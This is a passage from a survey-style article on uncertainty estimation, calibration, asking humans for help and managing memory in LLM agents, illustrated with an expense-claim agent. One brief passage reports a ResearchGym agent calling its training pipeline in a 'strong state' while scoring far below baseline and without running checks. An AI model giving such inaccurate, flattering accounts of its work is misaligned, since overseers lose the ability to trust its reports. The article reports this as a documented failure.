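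Kuhn and colleagues introduced this measure, semantic entropy, in 2023. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the usual grouping rule, which puts two answers together if each implies the other. Each group's share can come from counts, as in *HalluScan* (2026), or from the probabilities of the answers, as in *Semantic Energy* (2025). The method takes a lot of computation because it needs several answers to every question, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a statistical shortcut that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance.

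Agreement between samples can reveal only errors that vary from one sample to the next. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer but can answer an equivalent question correctly. Other errors persist whatever changes at inference, for instance because the information was missing from the training data. With this second kind, all five samples may contain the same mistake, and the entropy is then zero. For example, the expense agent could have left out the names in all five samples before the finance clerk explained the guest rule.

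The last option is to have a separate critic score the proposed answer. The critic can be a second model or a second call to the same one, and it can use evidence that the first call did not have. Without such evidence, it may repeat the first model's mistakes, as GPT-5.4 did when it regraded another model's factual answers.

### Why whole tasks are harder

If an agent takes ten steps and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, provided the errors are independent. In most tasks they are not, because an error changes the situation the agent faces at the next step. An expense agent that opens the form for travel instead of meals will probably fill in several fields wrongly. With the same 95% per step, the chance of ten correct steps could be as high as 95%, if all the errors fall in the same few attempts, or as low as 50%, if no attempt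 contains more than one error.

Lin and colleagues show the problem with a coin. Suppose that two steps both succeed on heads and both fail on tails. A confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each step, but the product is 25%, while the true chance of success is 50%. If the second step succeeds on tails instead, the product is still 25% and the true chance is zero. For any two steps,

Pr(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₂)

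where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the covariance measures how far the two outcomes go together. No confidence figure for a single step contains that last term. The calculation also assumes that a failed step ruins the task, which is too pessimistic for agents that can notice an error and try again.

Agents can also become less uncertain as they work. If a receipt is blurred and the total might be 48 or 84 euros, the expense agent can enlarge the image or ask the employee. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, propose a framework that allows for this. For a trajectory F of *T* turns, they write the total uncertainty as

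U(F) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)]

E₀ is the task specification and O₀ the user's first request. Aᵢ is the agent's action in turn *i*, Oᵢ is what it gets back, and Eᵢ is the state of the environment, including the record of the interaction so far. The vertical bar means "given". U is typically entropy, for which the sum is exact. Most methods for single answers use only one of these terms, the uncertainty of the answer given the question. In the full sum, the later action terms are smaller once the agent can read the receipt clearly, because the amount to enter is no longer in doubt.

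The observation terms are difficult to estimate. Oh and colleagues used the agent's model to estimate the probabilities of a simulated customer's messages, and the estimates differed markedly from the probabilities under the model that wrote them. High entropy also doesn't always mean that failure is likely. An agent may be unsure whether to fill in the date or the amount first, but both are good options, so its uncertainty doesn't indicate whether the claim will go through.

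Oh and colleagues tested simpler estimates, averaged over the agent's turns, on τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of companies such as a shop or a telephone provider. They used GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, both since superseded. Token probabilities, token entropy and stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.60 on the shop tasks and between 0.58 and 0.69 on the telephone tasks. Kimi failed only 3.5% of the telephone tasks, so its figures there are based on very few failures. On the telephone tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end in failed runs than in successful ones.

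An agent can therefore become less uncertain because it has committed to a mistake. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, reports, for example, that one agent described its training pipeline as in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. The agent had not run a basic check or compared its results with the baseline before making such statements.

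Lin and colleagues recommend measuring calibration separately at several points in a run. If an agent always reports 80% confidence but is right 90% of the time early on and 70% of the time later, the pooled results can show no gap between average confidence and accuracy, even though the late estimates are 10 points too high. In tests with four models and up to 50 steps, they found overconfidence that appeared only late in the run and disappeared when they pooled the results. Stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

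### Comparing the estimates on agents

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared the main estimates on 478 tasks from τ²-bench and BFCL-v4, a test of tool use. They ran five models, from the old GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, none of them a leading model at the time. To measure agreement, they ran each whole task three more times and compared the runs. For each type of estimate, the table shows the best AUROC on each combination of model and dataset, averaged over all combinations.

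| Estimate | Extra work per task | Variants | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | At least 12 | 0.63 |
| The model's own assessment of its run | One call | 2 | 0.69 |
| Same kinds of action in the other runs | Three runs | 4 | 0.71 |
| No contradiction between final messages | Three runs and six comparisons | 1 | 0.60 |
| Same outcome, according to another model | Three runs and three calls | 1 | 0.69 |

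Choosing the best variant after seeing the results favours the rows with many variants, so the 0.63 for token probabilities is biased upwards. How well token probabilities performed depended heavily on how Bouchard and Chauhan combined the turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telephone tasks, averaging over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73. Using the first turn alone gave 0.23, meaning that the more confident runs failed more often. Someone deploying an agent would have to choose between these rules without knowing which one worked.

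The model's own assessment is the most efficient method, although it was also unreliable in places. P(True) had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL-v4 and 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. Agreement failed for GPT-4o-mini on the telephone tasks (0.34), where the model succeeded only 11% of the time and most comparisons were between two failures. Many of these differences could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals typically extended about 0.10 on either side.

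All these scores were also calculated after the run had finished, but an agent needs an estimate before it acts if it is to stop a bad action. An expense agent can't submit the same claim four times to see whether it gets the same result, so it would need a test copy of the form to measure agreement.

### Critic Experience Bank

Critic Experience Bank (CEB), which Zeng and colleagues published in July 2026, gives a critic access to the results of earlier actions. Most of the memory systems described so far store lessons about what to do. This one stores evidence about how far to trust a proposed step:

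1. The agent proposes an action. Before it runs, the critic receives the task, the current state and the history, together with up to two similar past actions that advanced their tasks and two that did not. A flag warns if the action repeats one of the last three.
2. The critic returns a confidence between 0 and 1, and the action runs.
3. When the trajectory is complete, a model labels every step as productive or unproductive. It does this five times, and the majority decides.
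4. Each step goes into the bank with its task, state, action, result, label and original confidence.

The search uses TF-IDF, which matches records by the words they share and gives more weight to rare words. The bank starts empty and changes only between tasks, so no estimate can use later results. When the expense agent handles a new dinner claim without guests, the search might retrieve the rejected one, with a note that the critic had given it 0.9.

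Zeng and colleagues used the same model as agent, critic and labeller. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Next-80B on recorded web tasks (Mind2Web), live web tasks (Mind2Web-Live), phone screens (AMEX) and shell commands (InterCode-Bash). The table compares the expected calibration error (ECE), in percentage points, of their method and six baselines using GPT-5.4, which was still a leading model a few months earlier. None of these methods needs training.

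| Method, with GPT-5.4 | Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live | AMEX | InterCode-Bash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 70.7 | 44.0 | 23.3 | 56.3 |
| Token entropy | 71.0 | 42.4 | 21.1 | 57.7 |
| Probabilities of five samples | 20.5 | 30.1 | 69.4 | 43.8 |
| Stated confidence | 50.0 | 52.8 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| P(True) | 39.6 | 41.6 | 23.2 | 40.2 |
| Reasoning, then stated confidence | 45.9 | 41.2 | 19.9 | 33.9 |
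| Critic Experience Bank | 17.6 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 25.4 |

CEB had the best or joint best ECE, Brier score and AUROC in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. On Mind2Web, ECE worsened from 17.6 to 31.8 points without the bank. It worsened to 24.1 when the critic saw only productive examples, so past failures are an important part of the evidence. The retrieved records added 644 tokens to each critic call, not counting the five labelling passes.

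CEB's calibration on Mind2Web is less impressive when compared with a constant forecast. Only 19.4% of the GPT-5.4 agent's steps there counted as productive. A forecaster who knew that share and reported it for every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.156, better than CEB's 0.206. Much of CEB's improvement in calibration may therefore come from showing an overconfident critic how often steps fail. But a constant forecast can't rank steps, and CEB ranks them better than the best baseline does, with an AUROC of 0.70 compared with 0.62.

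The benchmark is also strict, counting any departure from the recorded action as wrong. Zeng and colleagues rescored the steps with a more lenient GPT-5.4 judge, which accepted 31.7% of them. CEB's Brier score was then 0.159, compared with 0.217 for a constant forecast. But the judge was the same model as the critic and the labeller, so shared mistakes could have improved CEB's score.

CEB's ranking had modest practical value. In a simulation on Mind2Web, a perfect reviewer corrected the three least confident steps of each task. Task success rose from 2.1% to 23.7% with CEB's ranking and to 22.8% with plain stated confidence. A ranking that always put the wrong steps first would have reached 34.9%.

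### When the stored evidence is wrong

A model assigned the labels in the bank, so some of them are wrong. To see how much this mattered, Zeng and colleagues built a second bank with the reference labels. On Mind2Web, ECE was 31.8 points with no bank, 17.6 with the model's labels and 16.9 with the reference labels, so the model's labels gave 95% of the improvement that the reference labels did. On AMEX, ECE was 22.9, 18.3 and 15.4 respectively, and the model's labels gave 61% of the improvement. The bank evidently still reduces ECE when it contains a good many ordinary mistakes. Part of the difference between the two banks may also come from retrieval, because changing a label changes which examples the critic receives.

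Mistakes that are all in the same direction could do more harm, and this comparison does not isolate them. Suppose claims without an itemized receipt pass the web form but later fail an audit. The labeller's only evidence is the acceptance, so every such submission is marked as productive. Each bad example then raises the critic's confidence in the next such claim, even though the agent is repeating the same mistake.

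A wrong lesson in the agent's knowledge store can also distort the other estimates. If the store contains "finance no longer needs receipts", all five samples may follow it, and semantic entropy will be low. The model may also state high confidence, because the lesson supports its answer. A developer could sample answers with and without the store, and check the lesson if they differ. A difference would show that the answers depend on the store, though a correct new rule would cause the same difference. Oh and colleagues list agents that improve across tasks as an open problem, because their framework covers only a single task, and an improving agent's memory, tools and weights can change between tasks.

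### TT-SI: practising on uncertain inputs

An agent can also use its uncertainty to decide where to spend more computation. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, describe TT-SI, short for Test-Time Self-Improvement, which briefly retrains a model on inputs it finds difficult. For each input *x*, the model computes a probability P for every available function *a*, such as "get team statistics". TT-SI turns these into shares and takes the margin between the two largest:

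*p*ₙ = P(*a*ₙ | *x*) / Σₖ P(*a*ₖ | *x*),  *u*(*x*) = *p*₍₁₎ − *p*₍₂₎

If *u* is at least 0.95, the model answers directly. Otherwise it writes one new example similar to the input, with an answer, and trains on it for five passes. The training uses LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model then answers the real input. TT-SI discards the added weights afterward, so, like Reflexion, it carries nothing over to the next task.

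Acikgoz and colleagues tested it on four collections of tool-use tasks with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small and now outdated model. Most of the tasks require the model to choose the right function and arguments, but not to carry out a long series of actions.

| Benchmark | Without TT-SI | With TT-SI |
|---|---|---|
| NexusRaven | 44.03% | 50.08% |
| SealTool | 66.67% | 72.43% |
| API-Bank | 70.08% | 74.34% |
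| ToolAlpaca | 37.86% | 43.70% |
| Average | 54.66% | 60.14% |

The average gain was 5.48 points, the same as in the conference version, *TT-SI* (2026). When GPT-5-mini wrote the practice examples, the gain was 6.42 points. The larger Qwen2.5-7B gained 3.02 points on SealTool, about half the small model's gain on the same tasks. The experiments include no leading model.

With the cautious threshold of 0.95, the filter caught 96% of the model's errors on SealTool but also flagged 53% of its correct answers, which sent 190 of the 294 inputs to retraining. Accuracy was 72.43% after retraining on those 190 and 73.47% after retraining on all 294, so the filter saved work with little loss of accuracy. But retraining only on the inputs where the model was confident still reached 70.07%. Part of the gain probably comes from practice with the output format, which helps whether or not the model was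 in doubt.

An input the model was uncertain about took 7.26 seconds on one NVIDIA A40 graphics processor: 0.87 to estimate uncertainty, 3.45 to write the training example, 2.05 to train on it and 0.89 to answer. An input it was confident about took 1.76 seconds. The average over SealTool was about 5.3 seconds per input, six times as long as answering alone. The real delay is longer because these times exclude loading, merging and saving the model files. Acikgoz and colleagues say those steps account for most of the added delay. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

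Since the model writes the answers to its practice examples, training on them can only strengthen what it has already learned. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that missing knowledge has to come from outside the model. After the dinner expense is rejected, the expense agent could generate a similar restaurant bill and train on it, but its answer would leave out the guests again.

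## Deciding when to ask a person

The expense agent could not learn the guest rule by practising on its own examples, but it could learn it by asking the finance clerk one question. Asking takes some of the clerk's time, so the agent needs a way to decide when an answer is worth that time.

### The cost of a question and the cost of an error

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of that error and *c* the cost of a question. If the answer would prevent the error, the agent should ask when

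*pL* > *c*

Suppose an agent's guess has a 4% chance of being wrong, an error takes people 50 minutes to fix, and a question takes them 3 minutes to answer. Asking would save them an average of 0.04 × 50 = 2 minutes of fixing errors but take 3 minutes, so the agent should go with its guess. Asking would save time overall only if the chance of error were more than 3/50, or 6%.

An agent that learns can reuse an answer. If the clerk's reply also settles five later claims with the same risk, the expected saving is 12 minutes, so the agent should ask. For *n* claims, asking is worthwhile when *npL* > *c*, and with six claims the break-even probability drops from 6% to 1%.

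Multiplying by *n* overstates the benefit of asking if the agent would soon discover its mistake anyway. If the form rejects the first wrong claim with a clear message, the agent can correct itself, and asking beforehand saves only the 2 minutes on that claim. If an audit finds the mistake six weeks later, asking beforehand saves all 12 minutes. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that weighs the benefit of asking first against the benefit of acting and learning from the user's correction.

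So far the answer has been right and the agent has applied it correctly. Without that assumption, the rule has to compare the probability of error before the answer, *p*₀, with the probability afterwards, *p*₁:

*n*(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* > *c*

*CAPTURE* (2026) analyses a single decision in which an agent must accept or reject something and may ask a person first. The agent follows the answer, which is wrong with the same fixed probability ε whether the right decision is to accept or reject. It should therefore ask when *p*₀ > ε + *c*/*L*, where *p*₀ is the probability that its own guess is wrong, *c* is the time spent asking and *L* is the time lost to a wrong decision. If 1% of the clerk's answers are wrong, using one answer for six claims still saves an expected 6 × 0.03 × 50 = 9 minutes, before subtracting the 3 minutes spent asking. If 5% are wrong, the clerk is less reliable than the agent's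 own guess, which is wrong 4% of the time, so following the answer loses an expected 3 minutes in addition to the 3 spent asking. Reuse increases the loss because the agent repeats a wrong answer on every claim.

*L* also has to be the loss from the specific error that the agent's guess risks. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that a dinner needs guest names. Adding names unnecessarily wastes 2 minutes, while omitting them when finance wants them loses 50 minutes. The agent's best guess is to add them, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes, so it shouldn't ask even though it is far from certain.

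Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this reasoning into a general rule for language models. The net value of a question *q* is

NetVoI(*q*) = Σ_y P(*y* | *q*) *V*(*b*_y) − *V*(*b*) − *c*

Here *b* is the agent's belief about what the user wants, *b*_y is the belief after answer *y*, and *V* is the expected value of the best action under a given belief. A question that could not change the action has no value, however uncertain the agent is. The model itself estimates the beliefs and simulates the likely answers. It asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts.

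Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer current, on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping from vague requests. In 18 of 20 conditions, the rule matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative, such as asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The rule needs no threshold, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give errors and questions. In these tests the researchers chose the weights, for example 1 point for the right animal and 10 for the right diagnosis.

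### Different questions, different answers

How often an agent can reuse an answer depends largely on what it asked for.

| What the agent asks for | Example | Where the answer applies |
|---|---|---|
| The user's intent | Should this trip go on the client's budget? | This task, unless it reveals a lasting preference |
| A fact | Who was at the dinner? | This claim |
| A rule | When does a meal need guest names? | Every claim until the rule changes |
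| A label | Is this claim filled in correctly? | This claim and others very like it |
| Permission | May the agent submit this 4,000-euro claim? | The action that the person approved |

An agent can't decide whether to ask for permission only by weighing the value of the answer against the burden of asking, because permission involves authority as well as information. An agent that is 99.9% sure its manager would approve a claim still needs the approval, and it needs a new approval for each claim.

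An explanation can teach more than a label because a label fits many rules. Suppose the agent knows that an 84-euro dinner needs guest names and wants to find the threshold, which could be any whole-euro amount from 0 to 83. Each yes-or-no label can at best halve the possibilities, so the agent may need labels on seven well-chosen claims. It would still not know that colleagues count as guests or that the rule started on 1 October. The clerk covered all of this in one reply. But an explanation usually takes longer to give and may leave out an exception, so an occasional label on a later claim is a useful check that the agent has understood.

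### Searching first, and asking in time

An agent can find some missing facts in old claims, emails or manuals without disturbing anyone. Let *r* be the probability that the records contain the answer and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *r*α(1 − α)^k / [1 − *r* + *r*(1 − α)^k]

With *r* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance that the next search succeeds falls from 30% for the first search to 21%, 14% and 8% after one, two and three failures, so at some point asking a person becomes the better choice.

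The formula comes from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), which models several agents sharing one person. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each agent can search, ask, or continue with parts of its task that don't need the answer, and it can withdraw a question if a search succeeds first. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since the person can reply while it works. The agents can't each decide well on their own, because the question the person should answer first depends on all the others waiting.

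Wang and colleagues designed a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated cases without language models, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and it was 18 to 31% lower than the cost of three common rules for when to ask. The policy was given the correct probabilities, which a real agent would have to estimate.

Delay can also make an answer useless. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed information from 84 task descriptions and supplied it at points from 10% to 90% of the way through the run. The study used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2, all of which now have successors. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tool-use tasks.

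| Missing information | Complete from the start | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| An input, such as the data source | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

An agent that learns the goal halfway through has usually spent its effort on the wrong thing. But in Gulati and colleagues' results on SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of software repairs, goal information supplied 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. This contradicts their claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The groups are small (18 combinations of model and task for the goal row above), so the exact timing is uncertain, but asking about the goal before starting is still safer.

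### Conformal prediction and robots that ask for help

The cost rule needs a realistic probability of error, and agents' stated confidence tends to be too high. Conformal prediction gets around this by using cases with known answers to set a threshold. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that took their next step from a language model, mostly PaLM-2L, which is long out of date. In its basic form, their method has four steps:

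1. Researchers collect *N* scenarios in which they know the right next step. For each one, they record a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to that step.
2. They choose an error rate ε, sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This is the threshold q̂. With 400 scenarios and a target of 85% success, it is the 341st score.
3. In a new scenario, the model proposes four possible steps, a program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.
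4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

For example, a person may tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. Suppose q̂ is 0.8, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.2 to remain. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot picks it up.

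The guarantee holds because, if the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the order. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st old score is therefore at least 341/401, or 85%, and in all those cases the right step is among the remaining options. This is true even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but inaccurate probabilities leave more options, so the robot asks more questions. In an office kitchen, the robot asked in 67% of scenarios with PaLM-2L and would have asked in 86% with GPT-3.5 to reach the same 87% rate of correct plans.

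Without help, PaLM-2L chose a correct plan in 62% of the kitchen scenarios. In another test, a robot arm sorted food over several steps according to a person's partly unknown preferences. With help, it completed 74% of the trials, against a target of 75%. Without help, it completed 38%. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials, because the method lets the robot ask as many questions as it needs to control how often it fails.

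The assumption that old and new cases come from the same distribution fails for a learning agent. Suppose the finance department sets the expense agent's threshold in September using 400 past claims, none of which failed for lack of guest names. In October the model may assign a probability of 0.95 to submitting a dinner claim without names, and since no other option remains, the agent submits it without asking. The agent's own learning causes the same problem, because each new lesson changes the model's probabilities, but the threshold was set with the old knowledge store.

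Ren and colleagues extended the guarantee to tasks of several steps by treating each whole sequence as one case and scoring it by the probability of its least likely correct step. The steps can then affect one another, but the sequences must still come from a fixed distribution. If the distribution changes, recalibrating on recent cases would help. Labelling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single steps and four hours for sequences. A finance department could manage that after a rule change it knew would affect the agent.

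### Thinking longer or deferring to a stronger model

Instead of asking a person, an uncertain agent can spend more computation on a step or hand it to a stronger model. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) tested handing steps to a stronger model. A small model proposes each action, and a large one takes over that step if the small model's uncertainty, calculated from its token probabilities, exceeds a threshold. The researchers used 100 practice episodes to set the threshold so that the large model would take over about five times per episode. A designer could limit questions to a person in a similar way.

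On 400 ALFWorld episodes, Qwen3-80B succeeded 68.3% of the time alone and 80.8% when GPT-5.2 took over about 15% of the steps, chosen by uncertainty. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded 78.3% of the time. The whole test cost $16.25 with the combination and $45.21 with GPT-5.2 alone. Choosing the steps at random still gave 77.0%, so most of the gain came from having a stronger model take some of the steps, and a smaller part from choosing them by uncertainty. In MiniGrid, a set of simple grid mazes, the combination reached 95.0% but GPT-5.2 alone 99.0%.

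The small model made most of its ALFWorld requests late in the episode, when it was already in difficulty. A person asked at that point would often answer too late, as in the tests by Gulati and colleagues.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested whether an agent's uncertainty shows where help is useful. They took 1,864 runs by two medium-sized open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, and intervened separately at every step except the last. They tried four kinds of help: reflection, a critic's feedback, an action from the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and advice based on a note about earlier failures. After each intervention, the agent continued to the end, which gave about 82,000 alternative endings.

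On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, uncertainty separated failed from successful runs moderately well, with AUROCs of up to 0.73. It was a much worse guide to when to intervene, as the best signal's ranking of steps had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the actual benefit of advice. Intervening where a judge had found a mistake helped less than intervening at steps the judge considered correct. Intervening at a random step of a successful AppWorld run lowered its score by up to 0.14 on average with Gemma and 0.32 with Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the kind of help.

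Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor, VoS, on the measured endings to predict how much an intervention would change the final score. VoS sends the note-based advice at the first step where the prediction passes a threshold. The threshold limits how many successful runs the monitor may disturb. The table compares VoS with ReDAct's trigger during execution, using each benchmark's own score in per cent.

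| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | ReDAct's trigger | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 76.1 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

The comparison allows one intervention per run, whereas ReDAct normally defers several steps. VoS also needs a new set of alternative endings for every benchmark, agent and kind of help, and producing these takes substantial resources. None of the four kinds of help involved a person, who may know things that no model does. But the results support using *p*₀ − *p*₁ in the cost rule instead of *p* alone, because a high chance of failure doesn't mean that help at that moment will prevent it.

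### Confident errors, tired people and wrong answers

If an agent puts the probability of error at zero, *pL* is zero too, and it won't ask however serious the error would be. In tests by Li and colleagues, Gemma's stated confidence was 1.0 at 86% of its steps. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, describes the same failure in coding agents that hold a wrong belief and don't notice that anything is missing. Other agents recognize their uncertainty but still make the error, or ask questions too broad to help.

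Random checks can catch some confident errors because they don't depend on the agent's uncertainty estimates. If a clerk reviews a random 5% of claims and each review takes 3 minutes, this adds an average of 9 seconds per claim. A repeated error that the clerk would recognize then affects 20 claims on average by the time the clerk reviews one of them. If each error loses 50 minutes, that is still a lot of damage, but without checks the agent might repeat the error until the next audit.

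An agent that asked about everything would leave fewer gaps but annoy people. HiL-Bench scores agents with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the share of their questions that address a real gap and the share of gaps they ask about. If an agent asks ten questions and three of them each address a different one of four gaps, it scores 2 × 0.3 × 0.75 / (0.3 + 0.75) = 0.43. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on Ask-F1 improved both the questions and the task results of a 32-billion-parameter model.

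Models differ widely in how often they ask questions. In 300 office-task sessions, Gulati and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its tasks (3% compared with 11%), though the models also differ in many other ways.

These figures count questions and do not measure how tired people become. Wang and colleagues assign separate penalties to interrupting someone and to the time spent answering, but keep both constant throughout the day. If people answer the twentieth question more slowly or carelessly than the first, *c* and ε should rise as questions accumulate. A query budget like ARIA's also limits the burden, but less precisely.

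The evidence on wrong answers from people is even weaker. Ren and colleagues assume that the person helps faithfully, Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct, and Gulati and colleagues use a simulated user who supplies the missing text. *CAPTURE* includes wrong answers in its theory but gives no evidence of how common they are.

Asking a second person can be worthwhile when an agent will reuse an answer many times. Suppose clerks answer a yes-or-no question about a rule correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Asking two clerks, and a third if they disagree, reduces the chance of a wrong rule from 10% to 2.8%. If each wrong claim wastes 50 minutes and nobody would otherwise notice the error, the extra questions take about 3.5 minutes and save an expected 360 minutes over 100 claims. The calculation fails if both clerks rely on the same outdated page of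 the finance manual, because they will agree on the wrong answer.

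## The knowledge store: writing, retrieving and retiring lessons

After the finance clerk explains the guest rule, the expense agent could save the whole exchange, a one-sentence rule or a script that fills in the guest field. Its choice affects how much it has to read in later tasks, which tasks the lesson helps with, and how easily the finance department can correct the lesson. The agent also has to keep what it saved up to date, because a rule that is correct in October may be wrong by January.

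### Six forms of the same lesson

| Form | For the expense agent | Cost of reading | Transfer to other tasks | Inspection by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | Every step of a dinner claim that went through | High | Good for near-repeats, weak elsewhere | Complete but slow |
| Short rule | "List the guests for meals above 50 euros" | Very low | Good wherever the rule's conditions hold | Easy, but the evidence may be missing |
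| Workflow | The order of steps for any meal claim | Low | Good for tasks with the same steps | Easy |
| Executable skill | A script that completes the meal form | Low, if the agent reads only a description | Good until the form changes | Takes someone who reads code, though tests help |
| One evolving document | A two-page guide to expense claims | Moderate, on every task | Good within one line of work | Easy while it is short |
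| Folder of files | Separate files for meals, travel and hotels | Depends on which files the agent opens | Depends on the files | Easy to browse, harder to check for contradictions |

Four trajectories of thirty 200-token steps each take 24,000 tokens to read, while four one-sentence rules might take 120. But the agent can save a trajectory without interpreting it, which avoids storing a wrong explanation like the one the Reflexion agent wrote about its mug and lamp.

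In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025), an agent running on GPT-4o-mini kept the whole trajectories of its successful attempts at practice tasks and used similar ones as examples for new tasks. Its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 73% to 89%. GPT-4o-mini is long out of date, and ALFWorld's tasks are so repetitive that a new task usually had a close match among the old ones.

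A short rule leaves out most of what happened, including where the rule came from. "Meals need guest names" seems as certain as the clerk's actual answer. Adding "finance clerk, valid from 1 October" takes a few words and makes it possible to check later whether the rule still applies.

A workflow leaves the agent free to adapt a step, while a skill runs the same way every time. If the finance department moves the guest field, an agent with a workflow can look for it, but a skill may type the names into the wrong box. Skills can still be extremely effective on uniform tasks. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), a model kept one document of notes and revised it as it worked through a series of questions. GPT-4o, another old model, improved from about 10% to 99% accuracy on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. It had saved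 a short Python program that solves nearly all of these puzzles, which are more regular than most office tasks.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives its hosted agents a store of text documents that appears as a directory in the agent's working environment (*Using agent memory*). The agent reads and writes these files with its ordinary file tools, and a person can open them too. The main risk is that the agent never opens the file it needs.

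### Which experiences to admit

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how much the choice of entries matters. They used three agents, mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about patient records, one predicted the path of a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on a network of connected devices. The agents started with 100 or 180 examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. Each entry contained a task and the agent's output for it. Before each new task, the agent read the one to four most similar entries.

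The table shows the success rate under four rules for admitting new entries.

| What the agent added to its store | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Whatever a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Whatever passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On patient records and driving, the agent did worse when it stored everything than when it stored nothing. The first three results for network attacks are too close to rank. In the driving test, the agent did worse even with entries that a language model had approved than with its starting examples alone. The model and the strict check approved almost the same number of entries (981 and 998), so the 14-point difference between them came from which entries they approved.

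Xiong and colleagues describe the last row as human evaluation, but they simulated the human by comparing each output with the correct answer. A real reviewer would miss some errors, so an agent in use would probably gain less.

The admission rule matters this much because the agents tended to copy a stored output closely when the new task resembled the stored one. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following and also found it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, neither of which is current. If the stored output is wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the mistake. If it then stores the new output, the next search can find two bad examples.

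To measure the damage, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same entries but replaced the stored paths with correct ones, and performance improved immediately. Because the retrieved situations were identical in both versions, the improvement can't be due to easier tasks, which the BIRD experiment couldn't rule out. When the driving agent stored everything, or everything a model approved, it fell further behind the corrected version over time. With the strict check, it started behind the corrected version but caught up and moved slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks.

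### Merging, indexing and retrieving

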